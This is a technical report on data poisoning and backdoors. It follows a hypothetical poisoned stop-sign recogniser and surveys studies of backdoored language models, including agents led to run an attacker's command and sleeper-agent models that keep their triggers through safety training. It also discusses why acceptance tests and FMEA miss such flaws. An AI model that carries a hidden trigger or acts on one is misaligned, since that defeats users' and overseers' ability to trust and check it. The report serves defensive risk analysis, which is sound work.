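Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets draw on more sources where an attacker can plant poisoned documents, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, the 2025 International AI Safety Report cites the 250-document result as evidence that larger datasets don't dilute poison.

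Some kinds of poisoning require more false data as the training set grows. In the threshold classifier described earlier, ten false points among 100 low ones moved the threshold by 0.82. Among 10,000 low points, the same ten would move it by less than 0.01, because every genuine low point pulls the mean back. The attacker would need 1,000 false points to move it by 0.82 again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage to language models also depends on the share of poison. They corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* change with model size and training time. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and did not test whether the number of corrupted documents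 matters separately.

Adding clean data probably doesn't dilute a backdoor because ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger. Even a million of them may give the model no examples of what should follow the trigger to counteract the poisoned ones.

Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name "Michael". The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts that didn't contain the name. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

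The researchers' explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training on those alone tends to link the German to the task. When clean lists show the task without the name, training links the German to the name instead. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to work, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added.

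One of their tests resembles the sign recogniser case. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, 500 of which had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". With few clean examples for contrast, the classifier labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never labelled unpatched digits as sevens. The carmaker's clean photos of stop signs could have the same effect, since they train the recogniser to classify unmarked stop signs as stop signs.

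The evidence that dilution does not protect against backdoors is weaker for complicated behaviour than for gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a model can learn to produce. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an *agent*, a model that acts on a computer, run an attacker's command when it encountered a rare string of characters. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of the test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, that fell to 1.4%.

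Those 2,500 documents are ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, but they were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the gibberish study. Hu and colleagues also measured success after further clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured it at the end of the initial training, so the lower rate isn't all due to the harder task. Each of Hu and colleagues' lower-dose results comes from a single training run. Because they kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens throughout, they can't tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset made the difference.

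The choice of trigger had a larger effect than one might expect from either study's document counts. At the 0.1% dose, Hu and colleagues' attack worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, compared with an average of 10.5% over three runs when it was the rare string.

Model size also complicates the argument, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so a bigger model might offset the dilution from a bigger dataset. Souly and colleagues increased both together in their main comparison. Their extra runs on half and double the usual data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of data and for the two smallest models. The fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same and the clean data grew a hundredfold, are better evidence that dilution itself has a weak effect. Hu and colleagues found that,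 on a fixed dataset, the attack's success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. None of these experiments covers the very large models that companies now sell, and a sign recogniser is much smaller than most of the models tested.

An attacker also has to get the 250 documents into the dataset. Souly and colleagues added theirs directly, but developers filter web text for quality and remove duplicates, and a page of gibberish seems easy to catch. If filters discard 95% of what an attacker plants, 5,000 documents are needed to get 250 through. Poison written as normal prose is harder to filter. Hu and colleagues say this of their own documents, and cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues in which planted content got into realistic web-crawl pipelines. The number of documents that pass a developer's filters may therefore matter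 more than the number it collects. Later training can also weaken a backdoor, but not reliably.

A bigger dataset does not protect the carmaker, at least against backdoors. But no experiment described here shows that 100 poisoned images among 100,000 would be enough to plant a backdoor in a sign recogniser, so the carmaker would have to test that on its own model.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

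All the experiments above took place on researchers' own copies or accounts. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found only one suspicious domain across both, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. This is decent evidence that nobody had used that method on those datasets by 2022, but the search did not cover other routes.

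The best-known incident involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft publicly blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users. It is unclear whether this was data poisoning, because users could get Tay to repeat phrases on request, which requires no learning, and Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show how many of the offensive posts came from what Tay had learned.

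Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let it through. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google ran the filter and could see the reports arriving, but no outsider has confirmed his account. It shows that people tried to poison a working system through user feedback, but not how much spam got through as a result.

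The evidence is weakest for poisoned malware samples. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning called ATLAS. One entry describes how researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed a sudden wave of samples from one ransomware family on a platform where security companies share suspicious files. Someone had used a tool to generate variants of a single file, and some of them didn't run. Companies that train detectors on shared samples could have included these files in their training data. The entry lists the case as poisoning, but whoever uploaded the files may have had another purpose, and the entry gives no before-and-after measurements of any detector.

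## Why a poisoned model passes its tests

Suppose the 100 poisoned images did plant a backdoor in the carmaker's recogniser, and the recogniser still passed its acceptance test. Every car the carmaker sells then has a latent hazard.

### What "latent" means

A latent hazard is a flaw that routine checks miss and that some condition in use can turn into a hazard. Whether a flaw is latent therefore depends on the checks as well as the flaw. The backdoor stays latent only as long as nobody tests a stop sign with the mark on it. The flaw does not have to be deliberate. A recogniser that misreads stop signs in snow because of unbalanced training data also has a latent hazard if the test images contain no snow.

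The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in large organisations, used the term *latent conditions* for weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators leave behind, such as an unworkable procedure or a badly planned maintenance schedule. They may cause no harm for years, until they combine with someone's mistake and local circumstances to cause an accident. The backdoor resembles a latent condition because it originates far from the crash in time and place. The carmaker's weak checks on the labelling firm are a latent condition in Reason's own sense. Unlike the attacker, though, the managers who left those checks weak did not want a crash.

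ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the narrower term *latent fault*. This is a fault that does harm only in combination with another, independent fault, and that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice within a set time. For example, a monitoring circuit may be designed to cut the power if the main controller fails. If the circuit fails, the car drives as before, and the driver learns of the problem only when the controller fails too.

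Engineers can estimate how often a car's monitor and controller will both fail because a dead monitor doesn't make the controller more likely to fail. If the monitor is dead in one car in 1,000 and the controller fails on one trip in 100,000, both go wrong on about one trip in 100 million. With a backdoor, however, the person who planted the flaw can also supply the trigger and choose the junction and the hour, so multiplying the probabilities of the flaw and the trigger would badly underestimate the risk.

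Regular testing, the usual remedy for latent faults, doesn't work for backdoors either. A car can test its monitor at every start because engineers know what a working monitor should do. Testing for a backdoor in the same way would require knowing the trigger.

### How a network learns an exception

A recogniser gives each class of sign a score and reports the class with the highest one. Let *S* be the lead of "speed limit" over "stop sign" for an image *x*. A much simplified version of what the poisoned recogniser computes is:

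$$S(x) = g(x) + w \cdot m(x)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the lead from the sign's shape, colour and lettering. The detector *m*(*x*) is 1 if the mark is in the image and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight training gives the mark.

Suppose *g*(*x*) is −6 for a typical stop sign, so the recogniser correctly reports "stop sign". While *w* is still 0, a marked stop sign also scores −6. But the attacker has labelled it "speed limit", so each of the 100 poisoned images adds a large error to the training loss. Raising *g* for stop signs in general would reduce those errors but increase the loss on all the clean stop signs. Raising *w* also reduces the errors, and it doesn't change the loss on unmarked images because *m*(*x*) is 0 there. With *w* at 10, a marked stop sign scores +4 and is classified as a speed limit, while the scores of unmarked signs stay the same.

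A real network also has to learn the detector *m*, partly with neurons it uses for other things, so clean accuracy can shift slightly.

### The stop signs of 2017

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested this on traffic signs. They started from a dataset of 8,612 American street images and a standard detection network that sorted signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a small picture onto signs in some of the training images, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. The picture was about the size of a Post-it note and showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They trained one model for each picture and compared it with an honestly trained one:

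| Accuracy (%) | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| **Attack success rate:** triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger added to images on a computer can also work as a physical object.

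In the sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons behaved much the same with or without it. The three groups correspond roughly to the detector *m* in the simplified formula.

The sign results suggest that *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, slightly overstates the problem when it describes compromised models as indistinguishable from benign ones under standard testing. Overall accuracy hardly moved for two of the three triggers, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell for all three, by 12 percentage points for the bomb trigger. A tester who checked each class separately against an unpoisoned model would have noticed the drop. But a carmaker normally has no such model and might conclude that speed-limit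 signs are hard to read.

The attackers in this experiment had more power than someone at a labelling firm would have. They trained the models themselves and could change the training settings, which they sometimes had to do in a companion experiment on handwritten digits. *BadNets* describes the attack in that companion experiment as succeeding with "only 10%" of the training images poisoned, which is a hundred times the share in the carmaker's case. The paper is good evidence that a network can hold a backdoor and still pass a validation test, but much weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could put one there.

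### From a passed test to "acceptably safe"

A carmaker that relies on its acceptance test is making an argument that depends on five premises:

1. The 10,000 test images are a random sample of the signs that the fleet will meet.
2. Every test image has the right label, so the testers catch every misreading.
3. The error rate in a random sample of this size is close to the error rate in the whole population.
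4. The signs on the road stay much the same after release.
5. Errors at the measured rate do too little harm to justify holding the recogniser back.

If all five hold, the carmaker can reasonably call the recogniser acceptably safe.

The statistical premise about sample size is sound, but any recogniser, poisoned or not, can pass the test and still make many errors in use. Suppose the recogniser reads all 10,000 images correctly, which is better than any real one is likely to do. The testers can then be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.03%. At 5 million signs a day, that rate would mean 1,500 misreadings a day.

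The premise about labels fails if the carmaker sends its test images to the same labelling firm. The attacker could then label a marked stop sign "speed limit" in the test set as well, and the testers would count the backdoor's output as correct. Test images need labels from people who did not work on the training data.

The premise about harm uses an average error rate, which counts all errors equally, but an attacker picks the errors that do the most damage. A recogniser that misreads a single stop sign at a busy junction could kill someone, yet it would have a lower error rate than one that confuses two parking signs 20 times a day and may hurt nobody.

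That leaves the premises about random sampling and unchanging roads. Both matter most when the trigger is rare.

### One sign in a million

Start with the case that favours the test, in which triggers turn up by chance. Perhaps a brand of shop sticker happens to resemble the mark, and one sign in a million that the fleet reads is a stop sign with such a sticker. If *p* is that share and *n* the number of test images, the probability that the test contains at least one triggered sign is:

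$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

So there is about a 1% chance that the test includes even one. Meanwhile, the fleet meets an average of five a day. A larger test does better, but it has to be very large:

| Test images | Chance of at least one triggered sign | Time the fleet takes to read as many signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3 minutes |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 29 minutes |
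| 1 million | 63% | 4.8 hours |
| 3 million | 95% | 14.4 hours |

Even if the test includes a triggered sign, it may not reveal the backdoor. A recogniser that is 98% accurate makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 images, and the triggered sign adds one more. An engineer who looks at that image will see a stop sign with a sticker on it and may well blame the error on the sticker rather than on poisoning. That would be a sensible guess, because stickers cause errors in unpoisoned models too. Gu and colleagues' unpoisoned model read 90.0% of clean signs correctly but only 82.0% of signs with a yellow square.

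Triggers need not occur at random, because an attacker can choose when to place them. The attacker has no reason to put the mark on a real sign before the carmaker has finished testing, so *p* is zero during the test, and so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, whether the test has 10,000 images or 10 billion. After release, the attacker chooses *p*. A single marked stop sign that five of the fleet's cars pass each day is enough to produce the one-in-a-million rate. The attacker could mark 50 signs on the same night, and every car would misread them because every car runs the same model.

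Testers could put marks on signs themselves, but they would have to guess the right one. Even a three-by-three grid of squares, each in one of eight colours, has 8⁹, or about 134 million, versions. The network may respond to marks that resemble the trigger, so testers may not need to try them all. But they don't know that the trigger is a grid of coloured squares, or even that it is a mark.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an attack in which the trigger was a dialect. The researchers fine-tuned small language models on ordinary instructions mixed with some prompts in African American Vernacular English, each paired with a toxic reply. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the smaller model became markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect, while its replies to standard English changed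 comparatively little. The trigger is common among people who speak the dialect, so testers who included them would find the problem quickly, but those who sampled only standard English could run millions of prompts without finding it. For the sign recogniser, a similar trigger might be the style of stop sign that one country uses.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how two signals, each harmless alone, can trigger bad behaviour when they occur together in a model that takes several kinds of input, such as images and text. Testing each kind of input separately would miss this trigger.

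### A medical model with good benchmark scores

A poisoned model that has no trigger can also pass its tests if they measure the wrong thing. Alber, Yang and colleagues showed this for medical language models in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, a US government health agency. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* identifies the dataset as The Pile and says that the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours.

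In the lowest-dose test of a study led by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) were replaced with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, add that the harmful answers followed adversarial prompts and that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. According to NYU Langone, popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

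Artsi and colleagues don't make clear whether the 4.8% is an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. If it means percentage points, about one answer in 21 turned from harmless to harmful. If it is relative, a model that used to give 100 harmful answers would now give about 105, which is a small effect. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at the lowest dose contained incorrect information, but without a clean model's figure for comparison, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the poison. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models gave more harmful answers on unrelated medical subjects.

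Unlike the sign recogniser, the poisoned medical model shows its flaw in answers to ordinary users. Alber and colleagues found the flaw by having those answers checked for harm. The benchmarks missed it because they mostly consist of questions with fixed answers, and a model can choose the right option in an exam and still give dangerous advice in a conversation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot serve as a primary safety signal. The same article describes prompt injection as a more pressing risk than poisoning for many tools that look up documents, so a hospital with limited time for testing might reasonably test for prompt injection first.

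### What later training removes

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after its general training, and a carmaker retrains its recogniser regularly. If this later training removed backdoors, the failure of tests to detect them would matter less.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots in two further stages, using clean data. In the first, the models learned from examples of helpful and safe replies. In the second, they learned to prefer the better of two replies. The researchers tried four attacks:

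| What the poison was meant to do | Trigger | Effect after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Survived: gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Make it repeat its private instructions | Yes | Survived: above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Make it comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe replies |
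| Make it favour a product or a false fact | No | Survived: a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The gibberish attack also survived at 0.001%, the same share as in the vaccine experiment. When the prompt lacked the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that standard testing might therefore miss the backdoor unless the testers know the trigger.

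The failure of the third attack is harder to interpret. It conflicts with a well-known 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agent" models kept their backdoors through safety training. Those backdoors may have been harder to remove because they were planted by fine-tuning finished models on a large amount of malicious data. The later training did not restore normal behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' models, which often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present, where a clean model would not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had received only about 5% of a full training run, may have been too weak to learn how to answer a harmful request coherently. A stronger model might keep the backdoor, so this result is poor evidence that safety training works.

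Gu and colleagues had seen something similar with images. They took a network with a backdoor for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network that started without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor had survived retraining, though it was weaker than before. When the researchers multiplied the weights into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful buyer might notice.

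A carmaker that downloads a general vision model and retrains only its last layers is in much the same position as the Swedish user. If the carmaker instead trains its own recogniser from scratch, retraining is even less likely to help, because the dataset still contains the 100 poisoned images.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Even a cleverer inspection than the carmaker's ordinary tests could miss a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any inspection that a computer could finish in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can build the model so that a few tiny changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, will get it approved.

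One of their methods works on any model and relies on digital signatures, the codes that software uses to prove who sent a message:

1. The trainer creates a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
2. The trainer adds a component to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.
3. If it is, the component changes the output. Otherwise, the model works as usual.
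4. Anyone with the secret key can alter an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding such an input would mean forging a signature.

An inspector who can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs will not find an input on which it differs from the original. One who can read the model's internals might still spot the checking component. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore devised a second method that evades even an inspector with the full model and its training data. The trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but replaces the algorithm's random numbers with specially constructed ones. Telling the constructed numbers from random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

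These results assume that the inspector has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. Most importantly, they assume that the attacker trains the model or controls the randomness in its training. The strongest guarantee covers only two simple model types (random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer), not the deep networks that read traffic signs.

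The attacker at the labelling firm can change images and labels, but the carmaker runs the training and draws the random numbers. The theorem therefore does not show that an attacker who controls only data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of poison inside trained models. They base this judgement on particular defences, and it does not prove that someone will always find the poison.

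Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that when an attacker works only through labels, the secret rule for what counts as a trigger can't be both easy to plant and infeasible for the defender to learn. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough for ordinary training to teach a model the rule, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that follows it about equally well. Kaneko tested a simple rule and one as hard as a cryptographic problem on four language models. The attacker and the defender succeeded together on the simple rule as they got more examples, but neither did better than chance on the hard one.

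The result comes from a recent single-author preprint and has limits that matter to the carmaker. It excludes attackers who design the poisoned images around a secret key, which someone at the labelling firm could in principle do. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs the model's internals, which the carmaker has, and examples correctly sorted into triggered and untriggered. The carmaker has 100 triggered images in its training set but does not know which ones they are.

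## Recording poisoning in failure mode and effects analysis

The carmaker's hazard log lists poisoned training data as a cause of H-1, in which the car enters a junction without stopping, but the cause's rating is still blank. Car engineers often rate causes with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Poisoning happens during production, so it belongs in a *process* FMEA, which covers the steps that produce a product, rather than a *design* FMEA, which covers the product's parts.

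### How to read a process FMEA

People from the departments involved go through the process together. For each step they write down how it could fail, what that would do to the product, why it might happen and what already guards against it. Each cause gets its own row, with three ratings from 1 to 10. This row, with illustrative ratings, covers honest mistakes at the labelling firm:

| Column | What the team writes | Entry for ordinary label noise |
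|---|---|---|
| Process step | The step and its purpose | Label images: give each sign its correct class |
| Failure mode | How the step can fail | Some images get the wrong label |
| Effect | What this does to the product or its user | The recogniser misreads some signs, and the car brakes needlessly or picks the wrong speed |
| Severity (*S*) | How bad the effect is | 6 |
| Cause | Why the step fails | Annotators are tired, or two classes look alike |
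| Occurrence (*O*) | How often the cause arises | 7 |
| Current controls | What already prevents or catches the failure | A second annotator checks a sample |
| Detection (*D*) | How likely the controls are to miss it | 5 |
| Risk priority number | The three ratings multiplied together | 210 |
| Actions and owner | What to improve, and who does it | Relabel the classes that annotators confuse most; data engineering |

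The detection scale is easy to misread. A 1 means the controls will almost certainly catch the problem, and a 10 means they have no real chance of catching it. On a common manufacturing scale, an occurrence rating of 7 means about ten failures per 1,000 items, which would be 1,000 wrong labels among the carmaker's 100,000 images.

The *risk priority number* (RPN) is

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

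so label noise scores 6 × 7 × 5 = 210 out of a possible 1,000. The team usually works on the rows with the highest numbers first, and rates them again after each improvement.

### The pipeline as a factory

The ML FMEA of Schmitt and colleagues treats the training pipeline as the production process and the model as its product. They reason that if every step is done well, the model should be good too.

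Their worksheet keeps most of the usual columns, including the three ratings and the RPN, and changes four. The process steps become the eleven pipeline steps, the failure mode is now a failure of the model, the cause is a fault in the pipeline, and the controls are established machine-learning practices. Their published template has these four columns already filled in, and anyone can edit it.

The analysis uses *guide words*, short prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", to find failures. At the preprocessing step, "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing", with poor handling of missing values as the cause and standard cleaning procedures as the control. This failure mode describes the step, not the model, so the analysis doesn't strictly follow its own distinction between the two. The distinction is worth following for poisoning, because the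 labelling step can look entirely normal while the model learns something dangerous.

Schmitt and colleagues don't offer the ML FMEA as a complete safety analysis. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), a public presentation with questions, the panel said that teams still need a formal hazard analysis first. Paul Schmitt added that severity ratings come from the analysis of the whole system, and that the individual processes supply it with occurrence ratings. The carmaker's labelling team therefore shouldn't decide for itself how severe a missed stop sign is, because H-1 and the injuries it can lead to already determine that.

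### What the listed failures miss

In the main text of their 2025 paper, Schmitt and colleagues describe 37 potential failures across the eleven steps. Deliberate corruption of the training data isn't one of them, though three come close.

At ingestion (step 3), they warn that a security breach could compromise sensitive data and cause ethical and legal problems. They propose encryption, access controls and audit logs, which they say also help keep the training data trustworthy. Those measures would hinder an outsider who tries to alter files on their way to the carmaker, but they wouldn't stop the attacker at the labelling firm, who has permission to edit the labels.

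At validation (step 4), they list invalid or corrupt data, and recommend checking file structure and searching automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicates. The 100 poisoned images pass the structural checks. More promisingly, they also propose replaying collected samples through a model and comparing the results. An older, clean recogniser would probably classify most of the marked signs as stop signs, which would not match their labels. But if that recogniser is 98% accurate, it also misclassifies about 2,000 of the 100,000 images, and honest annotators have mislabelled another 1,000. The poisoned images would make up only about one in 30 of the mismatches. If the older recogniser was trained on the same poisoned images, its output might match all their labels.

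Following the advice against on-line learning at deployment (step 9) stops users from corrupting the recogniser between tests, but poisoned data can still reach it through ordinary retraining.

Some practices they recommend for other failures don't work against poisoning. For example, they suggest *k-fold cross-validation* to guard against a model that has merely memorised its data. The team splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been tested on. If 100 images are poisoned, each part contains about 20 of them. A model that learns the backdoor from the other 80 will give those 20 the attacker's label, and the test will count these answers as correct.

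Feedback loops are another example of a mitigation that can let in poisoned data. Schmitt and colleagues list ignoring user feedback as a failure and recommend feedback loops. These help the recogniser keep up with new signs but also let in corrections from dishonest drivers. A team following the ML FMEA should therefore check whether each mitigation lets new people contribute data.

The method's developers think it applies to attacks. At the event, a panellist gave the example of someone deliberately mislabelling images to cause unexpected behaviour, and said that a process FMEA could help to detect this. That slightly overstates what an FMEA can do, since a worksheet can't detect mislabelling. It can make a team notice that they have no check for malicious labels, provided that someone adds a row for them.

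Other lists include poisoning by name. A machine-learning risk analysis in slides on an IEEE events site lists seven risks to datasets, such as poisoning, and eight risks in assembling them, such as annotation. The ML FMEA template is also more detailed than the paper's main text. Schmitt said at the event that the authors had put in every failure mode and cause they could come up with. The carmaker should search its current copy of the template for deliberate corruption and add a row for it if there isn't one.

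### The row for the 100 images

Here is what that row could look like, again with illustrative ratings:

| Column | Entry for poisoning |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Label images (part of step 5, preprocessing) |
| Failure mode of the model | Reports a speed limit for any stop sign that bears a certain mark, and reads other signs normally |
| Effect | The car enters a junction without stopping (H-1), and people may suffer injury (L-1) |
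| Severity | 10 |
| Cause in the pipeline | Someone at the labelling firm adds the mark to 100 images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit" |
| Occurrence | 2 |
| Current controls | File checks; a second annotator checks a sample; acceptance test on 10,000 images |
| Detection | 10 |
| RPN | 200 |
| Actions | Compare returned images with the originals; record who labelled each one; have other people label the test set |
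| Owner | Data engineering, with the security team |

The detection rating is 10 because none of the current controls is likely to expose the backdoor.

The 2 for occurrence is much less certain. On the manufacturing scale it means at most one failure per million items, but it isn't obvious what counts as an item. If the team counts images after a successful attack, one in 1,000 is bad, which would rate a 5 or a 6 and raise the RPN to 500 or 600. If it counts attacks on labelling firms, it has no figures to use, which is why security standards use a different kind of rating. The team has guessed that such attacks are very rare.

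In their 2026 follow-up, Schmitt and colleagues introduced severity, occurrence and detection criteria designed for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. This row would also fit better under their new ground-truth step.

The carmaker needs similar rows for poisoning through the public dataset at step 2, its own storage at step 3 and drivers' corrections at step 11. All three routes can lead to H-1, so their rows also get a severity rating of 10, but their occurrence and detection ratings may differ.

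### Why label noise ranks first

Poisoning has a risk priority number (RPN) of 200 and label noise has an RPN of 210, so a team that works down the list by RPN will address annotator fatigue before an attack that could kill someone.

The ten-point gap means very little. If the team rated the occurrence of poisoning 3 instead of 2, its RPN would rise to 300. If it rated the detection of label noise 4 instead of 5, the RPN for label noise would fall to 168. Either change would reverse the order, and two reasonable engineers could easily differ by a point on either rating.

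A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies ratings that only indicate order. Multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as exactly twice as bad as a 5, which nothing in the scale supports. Suppose another fault makes the dashboard show the wrong parking symbol. With a severity of 4, an occurrence of 5 and a detection rating of 10, it scores 200, the same as the poisoned stop signs.

*Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* (2023), one of many works that criticise the RPN, objects to subjective ratings and proposes using machine learning to predict risk from past FMEA records. That might improve the rating for label noise, which the carmaker sees all the time, but it wouldn't help with poisoning, because the carmaker has no records of past attacks.

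### Action priority

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with *action priority*. The team still assigns the same three ratings, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. These are the parts that matter for the two rows:

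| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| **9–10** | **2–3** | **High (poisoning)** | Medium | Low | Low |
| 9–10 | 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **4–6** | **6–7** | Medium | **Medium (label noise)** | Medium | Low |
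| 4–6 | 4–5 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 4–6 | 1–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Poisoning is now High and label noise is Medium, which reverses their order. The wrong parking symbol is also Medium. For a High row, the team must either improve the controls or explain in writing why the existing ones are good enough. It should do the same for a Medium row and may do so for a Low row. Schmitt and colleagues cite this handbook, but their 2025 template still has a column for the RPN. The carmaker could add a column for action priority without changing any ratings.

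The reversal depends on giving label noise a severity of 6, which assumes that scattered mistakes make the recogniser slightly worse at many signs. A stricter team would rate label noise by the worst effect it could have. Enough accidental mislabels on stop signs could also make a car miss one, so that team would give label noise a severity of 10, and it would be High too.

The table can give poisoning too low a priority if the team chooses a rating without evidence. If the team rates occurrence 1 because it believes nobody has ever attacked its labelling firm, the priority drops to Low, even though severity and detection are both rated 10. The handbook reserves a 1 for causes that prevention has effectively eliminated, and the absence of known attacks is not evidence of that. The priority also falls from High to Low if the carmaker buys a backdoor scanner and lowers the detection rating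 from 10 to 4. It should lower the rating only if it has evidence that the scanner finds backdoors of this kind in sign recognisers.

### STRIDE-AI

A better way of ranking rows doesn't help if nobody writes the row for poisoning. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, describe a method called STRIDE-AI that makes it harder to leave out. It starts from *assets*, the things of value that a pipeline uses or produces, such as labelled data or a trained model. The team goes through four steps:

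1. List what each asset is supposed to do.
2. Note what each function needs from other assets.
3. Identify defects that could impair the function. These are the failure modes, and each gets causes or effects.
4. Map the failure modes to threats.

Mauri and Damiani list questions to help with the third step. Most of them, such as what has gone wrong with the asset in the past, would suit any FMEA. One question, how someone could abuse or misuse the asset, prompts the team to consider an attacker before it has any record of an attack.

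The fourth step uses STRIDE, a checklist of threats that originated at Microsoft. Each letter stands for a threat, and each threat violates a security property:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example for the sign recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone poses as the labelling firm and sends the carmaker files |
| Tampering | Integrity | An annotator adds the mark and changes the labels |
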